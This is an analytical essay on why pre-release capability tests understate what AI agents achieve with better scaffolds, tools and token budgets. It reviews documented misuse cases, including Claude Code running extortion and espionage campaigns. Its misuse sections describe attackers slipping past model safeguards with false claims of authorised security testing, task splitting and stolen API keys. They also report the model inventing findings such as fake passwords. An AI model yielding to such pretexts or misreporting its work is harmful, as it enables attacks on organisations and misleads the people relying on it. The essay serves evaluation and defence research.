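Let *C*(*T*, *S*, *B*) be the rate at which a model succeeds at a fixed set of tasks with tools *T*, scaffold *S* and budget *B*. The budget covers tokens, running time and the number of attempts. A tester measures one combination, *C*(*T*₀, *S*₀, *B*₀). After release, a user can pick any combination from a set *R*, which contains everything that user has the money, skill and access to build. The best result within the user's reach is

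*C*\* = max *C*(*T*, *S*, *B*), taken over all (*T*, *S*, *B*) in *R*.

If the tested combination belongs to *R*, then *C*\* ≥ *C*(*T*₀, *S*₀, *B*₀), because the largest value in a set can't be smaller than one of its members. This doesn't assume that tools help, since the user can disconnect a tool that makes the model worse, leaving *C*\* unchanged. Only experiments can show how far *C*\* lies above the measured score.

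The inequality can fail when testers have something the attacker lacks, such as a version of the model with safeguards turned off, tools written by experts, or a signal that tells the model whether each answer is correct. The tested combination then lies outside *R*, and the attacker's best result may be lower than the tester's. A high score from a well-equipped laboratory is a lower bound on what a state that has stolen the model could achieve, but not necessarily on what a customer with an ordinary account could.

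Chance can also push a reported score above the true rate. Suppose a tester tries 20 scaffolds on 50 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50% with each scaffold. The best of the 20 scores will be about 63% on average. A developer that reports its highest score should therefore run the winning scaffold again on new tasks.

*C* measures ability, not misuse. If alarms on the target's network stop most attacks, a tool that doubles *C* on an undefended test range may add little harm.

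### Many attempts and many steps

If a model succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). This assumes that the attempts are independent, that each has the same 5% chance, and that the attacker can start afresh every time. The attacker also has to recognise success. An attacker who can't check the 50 answers can only pick one at random, which brings the chance back to 5%.

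In cybersecurity, attackers can often meet the last condition. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, point out that a successful break-in is usually obvious to the person who made it. An attacker can also start over as often as they like on a copy of the software, but a live system may lock accounts or block an address after a few failures.

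The weakest assumption is that attempts are independent. A 5% average might mean that the model has a one in 20 chance on every task, or that it always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others. In the second case, 50 attempts at each task would still solve only 5% of them. *ShellBench* (2026), which compares models and scaffolds on everyday computer tasks, reports results for three attempts at each task. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single attempts. If every attempt had an independent 62.5% chance of passing, the model would have passed at least one of three about 95% of the time and all three about 24% of the time. The actual figures were 75.1% and 48.8%, so attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

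An attacker can also use the results of each attempt to improve the next. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compares this approach with separate attempts on 15 hard programming tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4. Separate attempts solved 80% of the tasks with a budget of 1,000 tokens and 78% with 5,000. A loop in which the model saw the results of its own attempts started lower, at 58%, but reached 93% with 5,000 tokens and at least 97.8% with 20,000. Fifteen tasks is a small sample, but the result shows why counting separate attempts can understate what a persistent user would achieve.

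Small gains in reliability per step can greatly improve a model's success rate on long tasks. If a model has a 90% chance of completing each step of a ten-step task, it completes the whole task about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). At 98% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. A gain of eight points per step, which might look minor on a benchmark of single steps, more than doubles the success rate for the whole task. Over 32 steps, the same gain raises the success rate from 3% to 52%.

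This example assumes that every step is necessary, that the steps succeed or fail independently, and that one failure ends the task. A scaffold can make the last assumption false by detecting each failed step and letting the model try once more. If the retry has the same 90% chance, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the ten-step task about 90% of the time. Undetected mistakes lower the success rate, because later steps build on them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) estimated that errors multiplied 17.2-fold when several agents worked separately, but only 4.4-fold when a coordinating agent checked their work.

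### Early measurements

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared many kinds of improvement on a single scale, which they call the compute-equivalent gain. It expresses an improvement as the extra training that would have achieved the same result. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with an amount of computing power *K*, without the improvement.
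2. Measure the performance *p*\* of the same model with the improvement.
3. Estimate the computing power *K*′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach *p*\*.
4. Divide *K*′ by *K*.

Toolformer, for example, was a fairly small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on some tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train. Toolformer's compute-equivalent gain on those tests was therefore more than 20, and the extra training took about 0.1% as much computing power as the original training. Teaching a model to use a web browser gave a gain of more than 13 on a set of questions. An agent scaffold gave a gain of more than 10 on a programming benchmark, but made the model about 80 times as expensive to run. Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5.

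Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other papers and had little confidence in any single one. The gains are also narrow. For example, a calculator makes a model better at arithmetic but doesn't give it the general knowledge that more training would. Before release, developers now train their models to reason in steps and use tools, so today's users can't get the same gains again.

The survey's proposal has held up better than its numbers. Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers keep a "safety buffer" by applying stronger protections before a model reaches the level of ability they consider dangerous. This leaves room for improvements that people make after release, but it is hard to decide how large the buffer should be.

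Two years later, Wei and colleagues measured how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent on a small budget. They tested an agent built on an openly available model on 36 exercises from a competition for high school students, and the basic version solved 58% on a single attempt. Eight hours of work on one high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36, improved its performance by more than 40%, which implies a success rate above 80%. The agent had no help from outside experts or stronger models.

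Part of this gain came from counting several attempts instead of one, so it applies mainly to targets that an attacker can reset. Further attempts and longer runs brought smaller and smaller improvements. The exercises were easy and the model is now old, so the figure is weak evidence of what current models can do. But testers should still follow the researchers' advice to keep raising the number of attempts and the length of each run until the score stops improving, and to publish evidence that it has stopped.

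### The same model with different scaffolds

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds each, and registered the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting any data. GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require a general assistant to search the web, read files and reason over several steps. One scaffold was a plain loop in which the model alternates between thinking and acting. Another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater who checks progress. The third had the model write a full plan and then carry it out in a separate phase. Starace gave each combination of model and scaffold three attempts at each of 139 questions, and completed 5,907 runs.

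The choice of scaffold made the largest difference for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. It answered 56% correctly with the plain loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. For GPT-5.5, the best and worst scaffolds were only 6 points apart.

The 28-point gap for Opus excludes runs that failed because of a software fault in its connection to Anthropic's servers. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap shrinks to 14 points. Excluding them is reasonable because the fault was unrelated to the model's ability. However, the fault may have affected some kinds of question more than others.

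The plain loop also had different tools from the other scaffolds, with a browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. In Starace's statistical analysis, the two scaffolds that shared tools gave Opus nearly the same advantage over the loop, so the tools may explain much of the gap. This makes it hard to isolate the scaffolds' effect, but it matters less for estimating what users could gain, because a user can change both at once. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning to save money, which is a more serious limitation for that estimate. The planning scaffolds may have provided a benefit that most users would already get from the model's reasoning.

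Extra structure can also make a model perform worse. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the Anthropic models, answered 22.6% of the easier questions when it had to plan everything first, about 23 points below its best scaffold. Kim and colleagues found an even wider range when they compared single agents with four kinds of agent team in 260 configurations, holding the tools, prompts and computing power fixed. Teams did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, but up to 70% worse on a planning game where each step depended on the one before.

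*ShellBench* includes 18 models that were each run with the same five scaffolds. The best and worst models were typically 47.9 points apart when using the same scaffold, while the best and worst scaffolds were typically 8.3 points apart when used with the same model. Among the five best models, however, the gap was 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between scaffolds. Selecting the top scorers necessarily narrows the range between models, but the comparison still suggests that the choice of scaffold matters as much as the choice among leading models.

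A gain of 8 points won't turn a poor model into a leading one, so these figures are evidence against the idea that a good scaffold can make up for almost any weakness in a model. But *ShellBench* used general-purpose scaffolds on everyday tasks. A scaffold built for a single purpose, like Vidoc's for finding flaws in code, may add much more on that task.

Testers can't get the best performance from every model simply by choosing the most sophisticated scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffold design, reports that GPT-4o scored 23.2% on software repairs with one scaffold and 38.8% with another, but that a scaffold's complexity does not predict how well it works. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 52,168 runs on six benchmarks and found that the ranking of scaffolds changed with both the model and the benchmark. *Finding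 the Right Fit* (2026) reports the same pattern across 66 configurations, though with only one run per task. A laboratory that tests every model with the same preferred scaffold will therefore bring out the abilities of some models more fully than others.

### Larger budgets

Building a scaffold takes some skill, but letting a model run longer takes only money. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of seven models on simulated attacks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Switching to a newer model made a bigger difference. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in an attack on a corporate network, while Opus 4.6, released eighteen months later, completed 9.8.

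A test can miss an ability entirely if its token limit is too low. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished a 32-step attack with less than 30 million tokens. A test with a limit of 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could finish the attack with more.

An attacker can easily afford such budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes joint work with Irregular in which models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Testing is expensive mainly because testers need to run many tasks several times each, whereas an attacker may care about only one target.

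In the same work, success rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 5 to 6 percentage points for each of about 4.6 doublings. The pattern can't continue past 100%, but it implies that a low score on a short run deserves little confidence while success is still rising with the budget.

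A larger token budget doesn't help everywhere. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than published tests usually allow. The table shows the average gain in points over the usual budget, or over the largest usual budget where published tests use different ones.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
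|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath: advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench: command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: software repairs | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench: medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro were small partly because testers already allow large budgets there and the increase was modest. That doesn't explain the result on HealthBench, where a budget about 600 times the usual one produced almost no improvement. On AISI's short hacking exercises, by contrast, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

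Feedback probably explains much of the contrast. An agent that writes code can run it and see whether it works. McFadyen and colleagues tested the effect of feedback by telling models whether each answer was right. Repeated attempts raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. Someone attacking software can see from the software itself whether an attempt worked, while someone with a biological plan would have to wait for laboratory results. The findings on cyberattacks may therefore not carry over to biological weapons.

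AISI also measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time, judged by how long the task takes a human expert. For current frontier models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increases the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour estimate is less certain because it exceeds the longest task in the set, which takes an expert 12 hours according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI kept the lower limit and a simple scaffold because, without the limit, the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The resulting estimates are useful for comparing models over time, but they are a poor guide to what any of the models could do for an attacker.

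### Whether newer models depend less on the scaffold

Several studies suggest that stronger models need less help. If so, the gap between tests and later use would shrink by itself. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), a full-featured coding scaffold added about 6 points over a minimal one for Qwen3-Max, but only 2.67 for the newer Qwen3.7-Max. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents stopped helping once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a task set. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained less than older ones from dividing a fixed budget among ten short runs instead of using it all on one long run.

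Starace predicted the same trend but found it only on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest of the three, depended on its scaffold the most. AISI likewise found that newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones do.

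These results are easier to reconcile if a scaffold's effect depends on how hard the task is for the model. Suppose a scaffold prevents a third of a model's failures. A model that succeeds 40% of the time would rise to 60%, a gain of 20 points, while one that already succeeds 90% of the time would rise to only about 93%. The scaffold prevents the same share of failures in both cases, but it seems to matter far less for the stronger model. On tasks that are still hard for the stronger model, the gain could be as large as it was for the weaker one. *Beyond the Model* also suggests that some models are too weak to use a complex scaffold at all, in which case the scaffold would at first matter more as models improved.

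The hard tasks matter most for misuse, because a developer's main worry is attacks that its model can almost carry out. So the smaller gains on easier tasks aren't a good reason to put less effort into elicitation.

Stronger models can also improve weaker ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a strong model wrote scaffolds for two other models, and the weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, gained more. The scaffolds were better when the strong model spent longer reasoning. The experiment did not involve attacks, but it suggests a way around restricted release. A person with access to a strong model could use it to build a scaffold for a weaker model that anyone can run.

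### Effects on safe behaviour

A scaffold can change how a model behaves without changing what it can do. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two medical products built on the same model. One answers a question about a drug interaction immediately, while the other must first ask what else the patient takes. Testing the model by itself can't distinguish the two products, because they differ only in their scaffolds.

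Vishwarupe and colleagues collected 180 transcripts from three models in four scaffolds to see whether such differences are predictable. One scaffold included an instruction to help users check the model's answers. This instruction raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score for helping users check answers from 0.42 to 2.00 on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-4o scored 0.33 in every scaffold. With about 15 transcripts for each combination of model and scaffold, the experiment could have missed a small effect on GPT-4o, but not one as large as the effect on Opus.

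*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a much larger study, found little effect on average. It scored 60,112 responses from six models on tests of bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Two common scaffolds changed the combined score by less than one point. A third, which split each question among several copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. The main reason seems to be that this scaffold often dropped the list of possible answers when it divided up a question. Changing a question from multiple choice to an open answer could by itself move scores by about 5 to 20 points.

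The averages also hid large changes in opposite directions. On the sycophancy test, the question-splitting scaffold lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a test of whether agents follow a bank's rules of conduct, reports a similar reversal. One model was the most compliant of four when a reviewer checked its work (93.6% of cases correct) but the least compliant when it had to search for the rules (82.1%). The differences in how scaffolds affected the four models fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

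None of these experiments measured whether a model refuses to help an attacker. Developers can't infer from them whether a scaffold would weaken or strengthen refusals, because a scaffold that makes a model more capable may leave its conduct unchanged or even improve it. The experiments still give developers a reason to test refusals in every scaffold they sell.

### Predicting a gain before anyone has tried the tool

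Developers would have less reason to worry about untested tools if they could predict what each tool adds. Kim and colleagues came closest to a general method. Their statistical model identified the best arrangement of agents in 87% of the configurations they had held back to test it, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in how well arrangements performed. Some of its inputs, such as how far errors spread between agents, also come from running the agents. The method can therefore help someone choose among familiar designs, but it can't forecast performance before any trial.

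Most of the predictions Starace registered in advance did badly. Starace correctly predicted that scaffolds would make a difference of at least 10 points for some model. The prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold failed on the harder questions. Starace also expected a team of agents to help with those questions, but the only clear improvement was for Anthropic's models. Planning ahead generally didn't help with tasks that involve reading files, though Starace had predicted it would.

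Starace also cites a study by Ndzomga, which covered 33 scaffolds and found that models tend to keep their rank when the scaffold changes, but their scores become harder to predict. The ranking is useful to someone choosing a model to buy, but less useful to a developer applying a capability threshold, because the threshold concerns what the model can do, not how it compares with others.

Token budgets are the most promising case for forecasting, since success often rises smoothly as testers allow more tokens. AISI is trying to forecast the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones, but still lists this as an open question. Testers have no similar trend to extrapolate when a model gets a new tool. If the tool supplies the one thing the model lacked, an impossible task could become routine in a single step.

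None of these studies predicted the gain from a new tool before trying it. Most of the recent ones didn't measure the effect of a single tool, because they kept the tools fixed or changed them together with the scaffold. The best figures for individual tools are still those Davidson and colleagues gathered in 2023, from models far weaker than today's. For now, a developer that wants to know what a new tool adds has to connect it and run the tests again.

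## Whether tests foresaw the misuse that followed release

Attackers have been connecting released models to tools since at least 2025, so their campaigns can be compared with what developers' tests had found. When a model was misused, the tests may have underestimated what it could do, its refusals and other safeguards may have failed to stop attackers, or the developer may not have anticipated that kind of use. In the cases documented so far, the tests were fairly accurate about what models could do. Most of the failures were in the safeguards, and some were in developers' assumptions about who would misuse a model and how.

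### Data extortion and espionage in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Claude scanned networks for weak points, collected passwords and disguised malware. It also read the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes.

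Anthropic doesn't say which version of Claude the criminal used. When it identified the operation in June, its newest models were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May. Tests had already shown that both had many of the relevant skills. According to The Stack, Opus 4 solved 22 of 39 Cybench exercises with standard security-testing tools. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* reports that Opus 4 completed 31 of 48 challenges and Sonnet 4 completed 25. One of these tests involved reaching a domain controller, a machine that manages accounts across a company's network. The criminal later had Claude identify domain controllers in victims' networks. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4*, published in July 2025, said that models were approaching human-level skill in some kinds of attack.

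The criminal worked on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security-testing software. Anthropic's testers had given Opus 4 a similar environment, so unfamiliar tools don't explain what went wrong either.

The main failure was in the safeguards. The criminal gave Claude a standing file of instructions, in which they falsely claimed to be testing companies' security under official contracts. A real security tester might write much the same thing. The extra classifiers on Opus 4 didn't cover cyberattacks, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under a lower standard of protection. The company began developing a classifier for this type of extortion only after it found the case.

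Another, smaller gap was in the uses that testers anticipated. The cyber tests Anthropic lists in the Opus 4 system card cover websites, cryptography, software flaws and networks, but not working out how much a victim can pay. That is ordinary financial analysis, which a hacking benchmark would be unlikely to include.

In November, Anthropic reported a more ambitious campaign in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The report again doesn't name the model. When Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, the most recent test results it had published were in a short August addendum for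 Claude Opus 4.1, which had about a page on cyber tests.

The attackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools, which they connected to Claude Code. They built their own scaffold, which divided each attack into small jobs, assigned them to separate copies of Claude and tracked the results over several days. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing an exploit, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

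The scaffold seems to have mattered more than any single skill. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared the group with other attackers whom Anthropic had banned. The group used 30 recognised attack techniques, about as many as each of dozens of attackers they rated as medium risk. They gave the group the maximum risk score because its scaffold could combine those techniques into a largely automatic attack.

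This was also mainly a failure of safeguards. The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms, and each small job looked harmless by itself. OpenAI later described this pattern in its threat model for GPT-6 Astra.

In one respect, the tests may have made Claude look more useful to an attacker than it was. During the campaign, it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as passwords that didn't work. A test that asks the model to recover a flag counts a false answer as a failure, but doesn't measure the time a real attacker has to spend checking every claim. Anthropic considers this need for checking an obstacle to fully automatic attacks.

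Outsiders have been able to check little of this account. The certification company AI CERTs notes that some researchers urged caution because of "limited independent validation". Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other security teams could look for. It estimated Claude's share of the work from its own reading of its logs. Claude at times received several requests per second, which shows that software was sending them, but the rate does not show how many decisions Claude made without guidance. These gaps weaken the claim about autonomy more than the claim that the campaign took place.

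### Publicly available models in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is easier to check because it lists many of the network addresses and domains that attackers used. Microsoft had also described the methods used in one of the cases in a July publication. The September report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table shows four of the cyber campaigns.

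| Attackers | What tools and scaffolds contributed | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage group | Rebuilt malware automatically when security products detected it | Email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records stolen |
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Searched 1.8 million Android apps for exposed passwords and keys | Data stolen from about 200 customers of one software provider |
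| One French-speaking activist | Coordinated several agents and found exposed keys to AI services | At least 14 of 42 targets entered, and records of people's political opinions stolen |
| Chinese-speaking group | Searched security products for new flaws around the clock | About 50 organisations targeted, and students' and citizens' personal data stolen |

The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but Anthropic doesn't say which version each group used. Tests had clearly shown that such models were improving. *Section 3*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives Cybench scores of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100% for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4 had scored 56% on a slightly different selection of the exercises nine months before Opus 4.6 came out. Anyone who read those scores as a forecast would have expected more capable attackers.

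The tests may have been less informative about new flaws. Opus 4.6 had rarely succeeded in exploiting Firefox, which made publicly available models look weak at this kind of work. Yet the activist used Claude to exploit an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and the Chinese-speaking group found several unknown flaws in a major security product. Both products may have been easier targets than Firefox.

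Some attackers got around safeguards that tests of the model don't cover. The activist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use Claude. Some ShinyHunters affiliates switched to a victim's keys during a break-in. This activity looked to Anthropic like the legitimate customer's. The weakness in account security would have remained even if the model had behaved perfectly in every refusal test.

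Guru and colleagues' data suggest that developers' most prominent tests also concentrate on a rare kind of misuse. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% used Claude to develop attack capabilities, mostly malware, but only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Cyber ranges test the rarer activity, which is sensible because that activity was the strongest sign of a high-risk attacker. But a developer that looked only at cyber ranges would get a poor idea of what most attackers want from a model.

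The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this increase. They also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the percentages may not apply to banned accounts in general.

None of these figures include the 2026 incidents in which agents under test acted on outside systems, because no malicious user directed them.

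### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Attacks increased sharply after the period that Anthropic's report covers. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning about AI agents, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining scaffolds built for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime, while others gave the attackers a foothold for later use.

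Attackers reportedly used Artex, the scaffold that received the most attention, against the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. On December 5, the bureau warned more broadly that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (December 2026).

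Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, November 2026). That is at least seven times the earlier daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many. The reports may also overstate the number of attacks, since one break-in at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to report a breach.

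The NCSC's warning lists six scaffolds, but the available accounts of it don't name any models, so nobody can compare these attacks with a particular system card. Where attackers used an open model, the system card of a leading closed model would have been the wrong place to look for a prediction anyway. Anthropic came closer to predicting the attacks through its monitoring after release. In September, it reported that attackers were downloading public scaffolds, including PentAGI, which is also on the NCSC's list, and that criminals were reselling access to AI models.

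There is good evidence against the most alarming interpretation of the rise. The NCSC said that attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the agents used tools a typical attacker could already get. It also said that the scaffolds were easy to detect, though future ones might not be, and that good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals much.

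So developers identified the right danger in their tests but emphasised the wrong part of it. Their most striking results concerned new flaws in well-protected software, while most of the documented attackers used models to exploit familiar weaknesses faster and with less work. Tests on cyber ranges with poor security were closer to the later misuse. The attacks Mythos Preview carried out there in April resembled the ones that became more common, although the public couldn't use that model.

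According to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026), researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but the share of flaws known to have been exploited by attackers has stayed near 1.4%.

But a steady share of a much larger total means more exploited flaws. If 1.4% applies to both years, attackers exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026 and fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025. Attackers may also not have had time to exploit the most recent flaws. The 1.4% figure leaves out break-ins that rely on stolen passwords and counts a flaw once whether attackers use it against one company or 10,000.

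The British warnings also show how quickly a verdict can become outdated. Martin (2026) reported on November 3, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise with the number of discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC described an increase in AI-assisted attacks that had begun in September. These statements may refer to different measures, but attacks also take time to appear in official accounts.

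### Whether the predicted biological misuse has appeared

System cards have included warnings about biological weapons since well before the autumn attacks. When Anthropic put extra safeguards on Opus 4 in May 2025, it most feared that a novice would recreate a known weapon. None of the cases Anthropic has published involves a biological attack or a novice who came close to one.

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes five cases in which trained researchers used Claude for work that could serve either medicine or weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* says they were using the models to develop biological weapons. Anthropic says only that the work could support weapons development, and it does not assert that the scientists intended harm.

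In one case, Anthropic's classifiers blocked requests for help with a research proposal on making a virus more dangerous. The requests came through a platform that served researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform's developer later used more permissive models for prompts that Claude would refuse, so the safeguard on Claude didn't stop the researchers from getting help elsewhere.

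Another researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on bird flu. Because of classifiers on the stronger models, this person could use only Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 for the work. Anthropic judged that these models had given mostly clerical help, which fits its earlier tests, where they fell well short of expert-level biology. This is one of the clearest matches between a test and later misuse, although Anthropic judged both the test results and the misuse.

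The other three cases showed a gap in the uses that had been anticipated. In one, Claude Opus 5 wrote a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. In the other two, researchers studied venoms and toxins. The classifiers mostly let this work through, as designed, because Anthropic had built them to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic now thinks that filters can't identify a specialist's intentions, and that the most advanced biological abilities should be available only through trusted access.

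These cases don't show how common such work is. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The absence of an attack is weak evidence that the warnings were wrong. If the true chance of an AI-assisted biological attack were 2% a year, the chance of seeing none in the 18 months since Opus 4 came out would still be 97%. The safeguards may also have made an attack less likely, so even a long period without one can't show whether the warnings were wrong or the safeguards worked.

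### What the record leaves out

Anthropic can see misuse only when it happens on Claude, and it misses some of that. Stolen keys make attackers look like customers, and some customers have agreements under which Anthropic doesn't keep their data. A person who runs an open model on private computers leaves no record with any developer. The published cases are therefore a poor guide to which company's models attackers use most. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of AI-enabled crime remain limited.

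Developers also choose what to publish. Anthropic calls its September cases the most notable and novel it had found, not typical ones. It has an interest in showing that it catches attackers, and perhaps in making its models look powerful, but it also has reasons to leave out embarrassing failures. The National (2026) quotes a critic on social media who complained after the September report that Anthropic makes claims that "cannot be verified". The complaint applies to the biological cases, where Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and agents, but it is too sweeping for the cases with published technical traces.

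Safeguards affect how much misuse is recorded on a model. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos models through August. The safeguards may have worked, but Claude Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about nine weeks by then, and only approved organisations could use the Mythos models. Fable 5 also passes cyber requests to an older Opus model, so some attempted misuse may have gone to that model instead.

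### How to score a prediction fairly

Most system cards don't contain predictions about misuse that could turn out to be wrong, so they can't be fairly compared with what happened after release. Developers report what a model did in tests and whether it reached a capability threshold, and readers have to guess what these results imply about later misuse.

The NCSC came closer in a forecast of cyber threats up to 2027. It judged that most groups other than the most capable states were "almost certain" to use or adapt commercial and open-source models, and the attacks of 2026 fit that prediction well. The agency also expected only highly capable states to achieve AI's "full potential" in advanced operations in the near term. It didn't define "full potential", so nobody can say whether a single activist achieved it when they broke into at least 14 organisations with Claude's help.

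A developer could avoid this problem by publishing, before release, the probability that a specific event will happen by a set date. For example, it might give a 30% chance that within a year someone will use the model through an ordinary account to break into at least ten organisations. The prediction should name the tools, the safeguards and the kind of attacker it covers. Zhang's proposal to fix the attacker's profile before testing would supply the description of the attacker. Incident reports would then have to identify the exact model, which Anthropic didn't do in either of its 2025 cases.

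Forecasters often score such predictions with the Brier score. If *p* is the predicted probability and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is (*p* − *o*)², and lower is better. A developer that predicted 30% would score 0.49 if the event happened and 0.09 if it didn't. A single score means little, so the developer would need to average over many predictions. The average should also be better than that of a simple baseline, such as assuming that misuse will continue at its previous rate, the comparison OpenAI used to judge its simulation of deployment. The predictions must include models and dangers that turned out to be harmless, because otherwise a developer that always predicts harm will look accurate.

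Safeguards need a separate prediction from the model's capabilities, because the number of successful attacks depends on both. If attackers make *N* attempts, the safeguards block a share *b*, and a share *s* of the remaining attempts succeed, the number of successful attacks is *N*(1 − *b*)*s*. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts. If the safeguards block 95% of them and a capable model succeeds in 40% of the rest, there are 20 successful attacks. There are also 20 if the safeguards block only half and a much weaker model succeeds in 4% of the rest. Outsiders who see only the 20 attacks can't tell which of the developer's tests were accurate. They also need to know how many attempts the safeguards blocked, preferably from an auditor who can check the logs.

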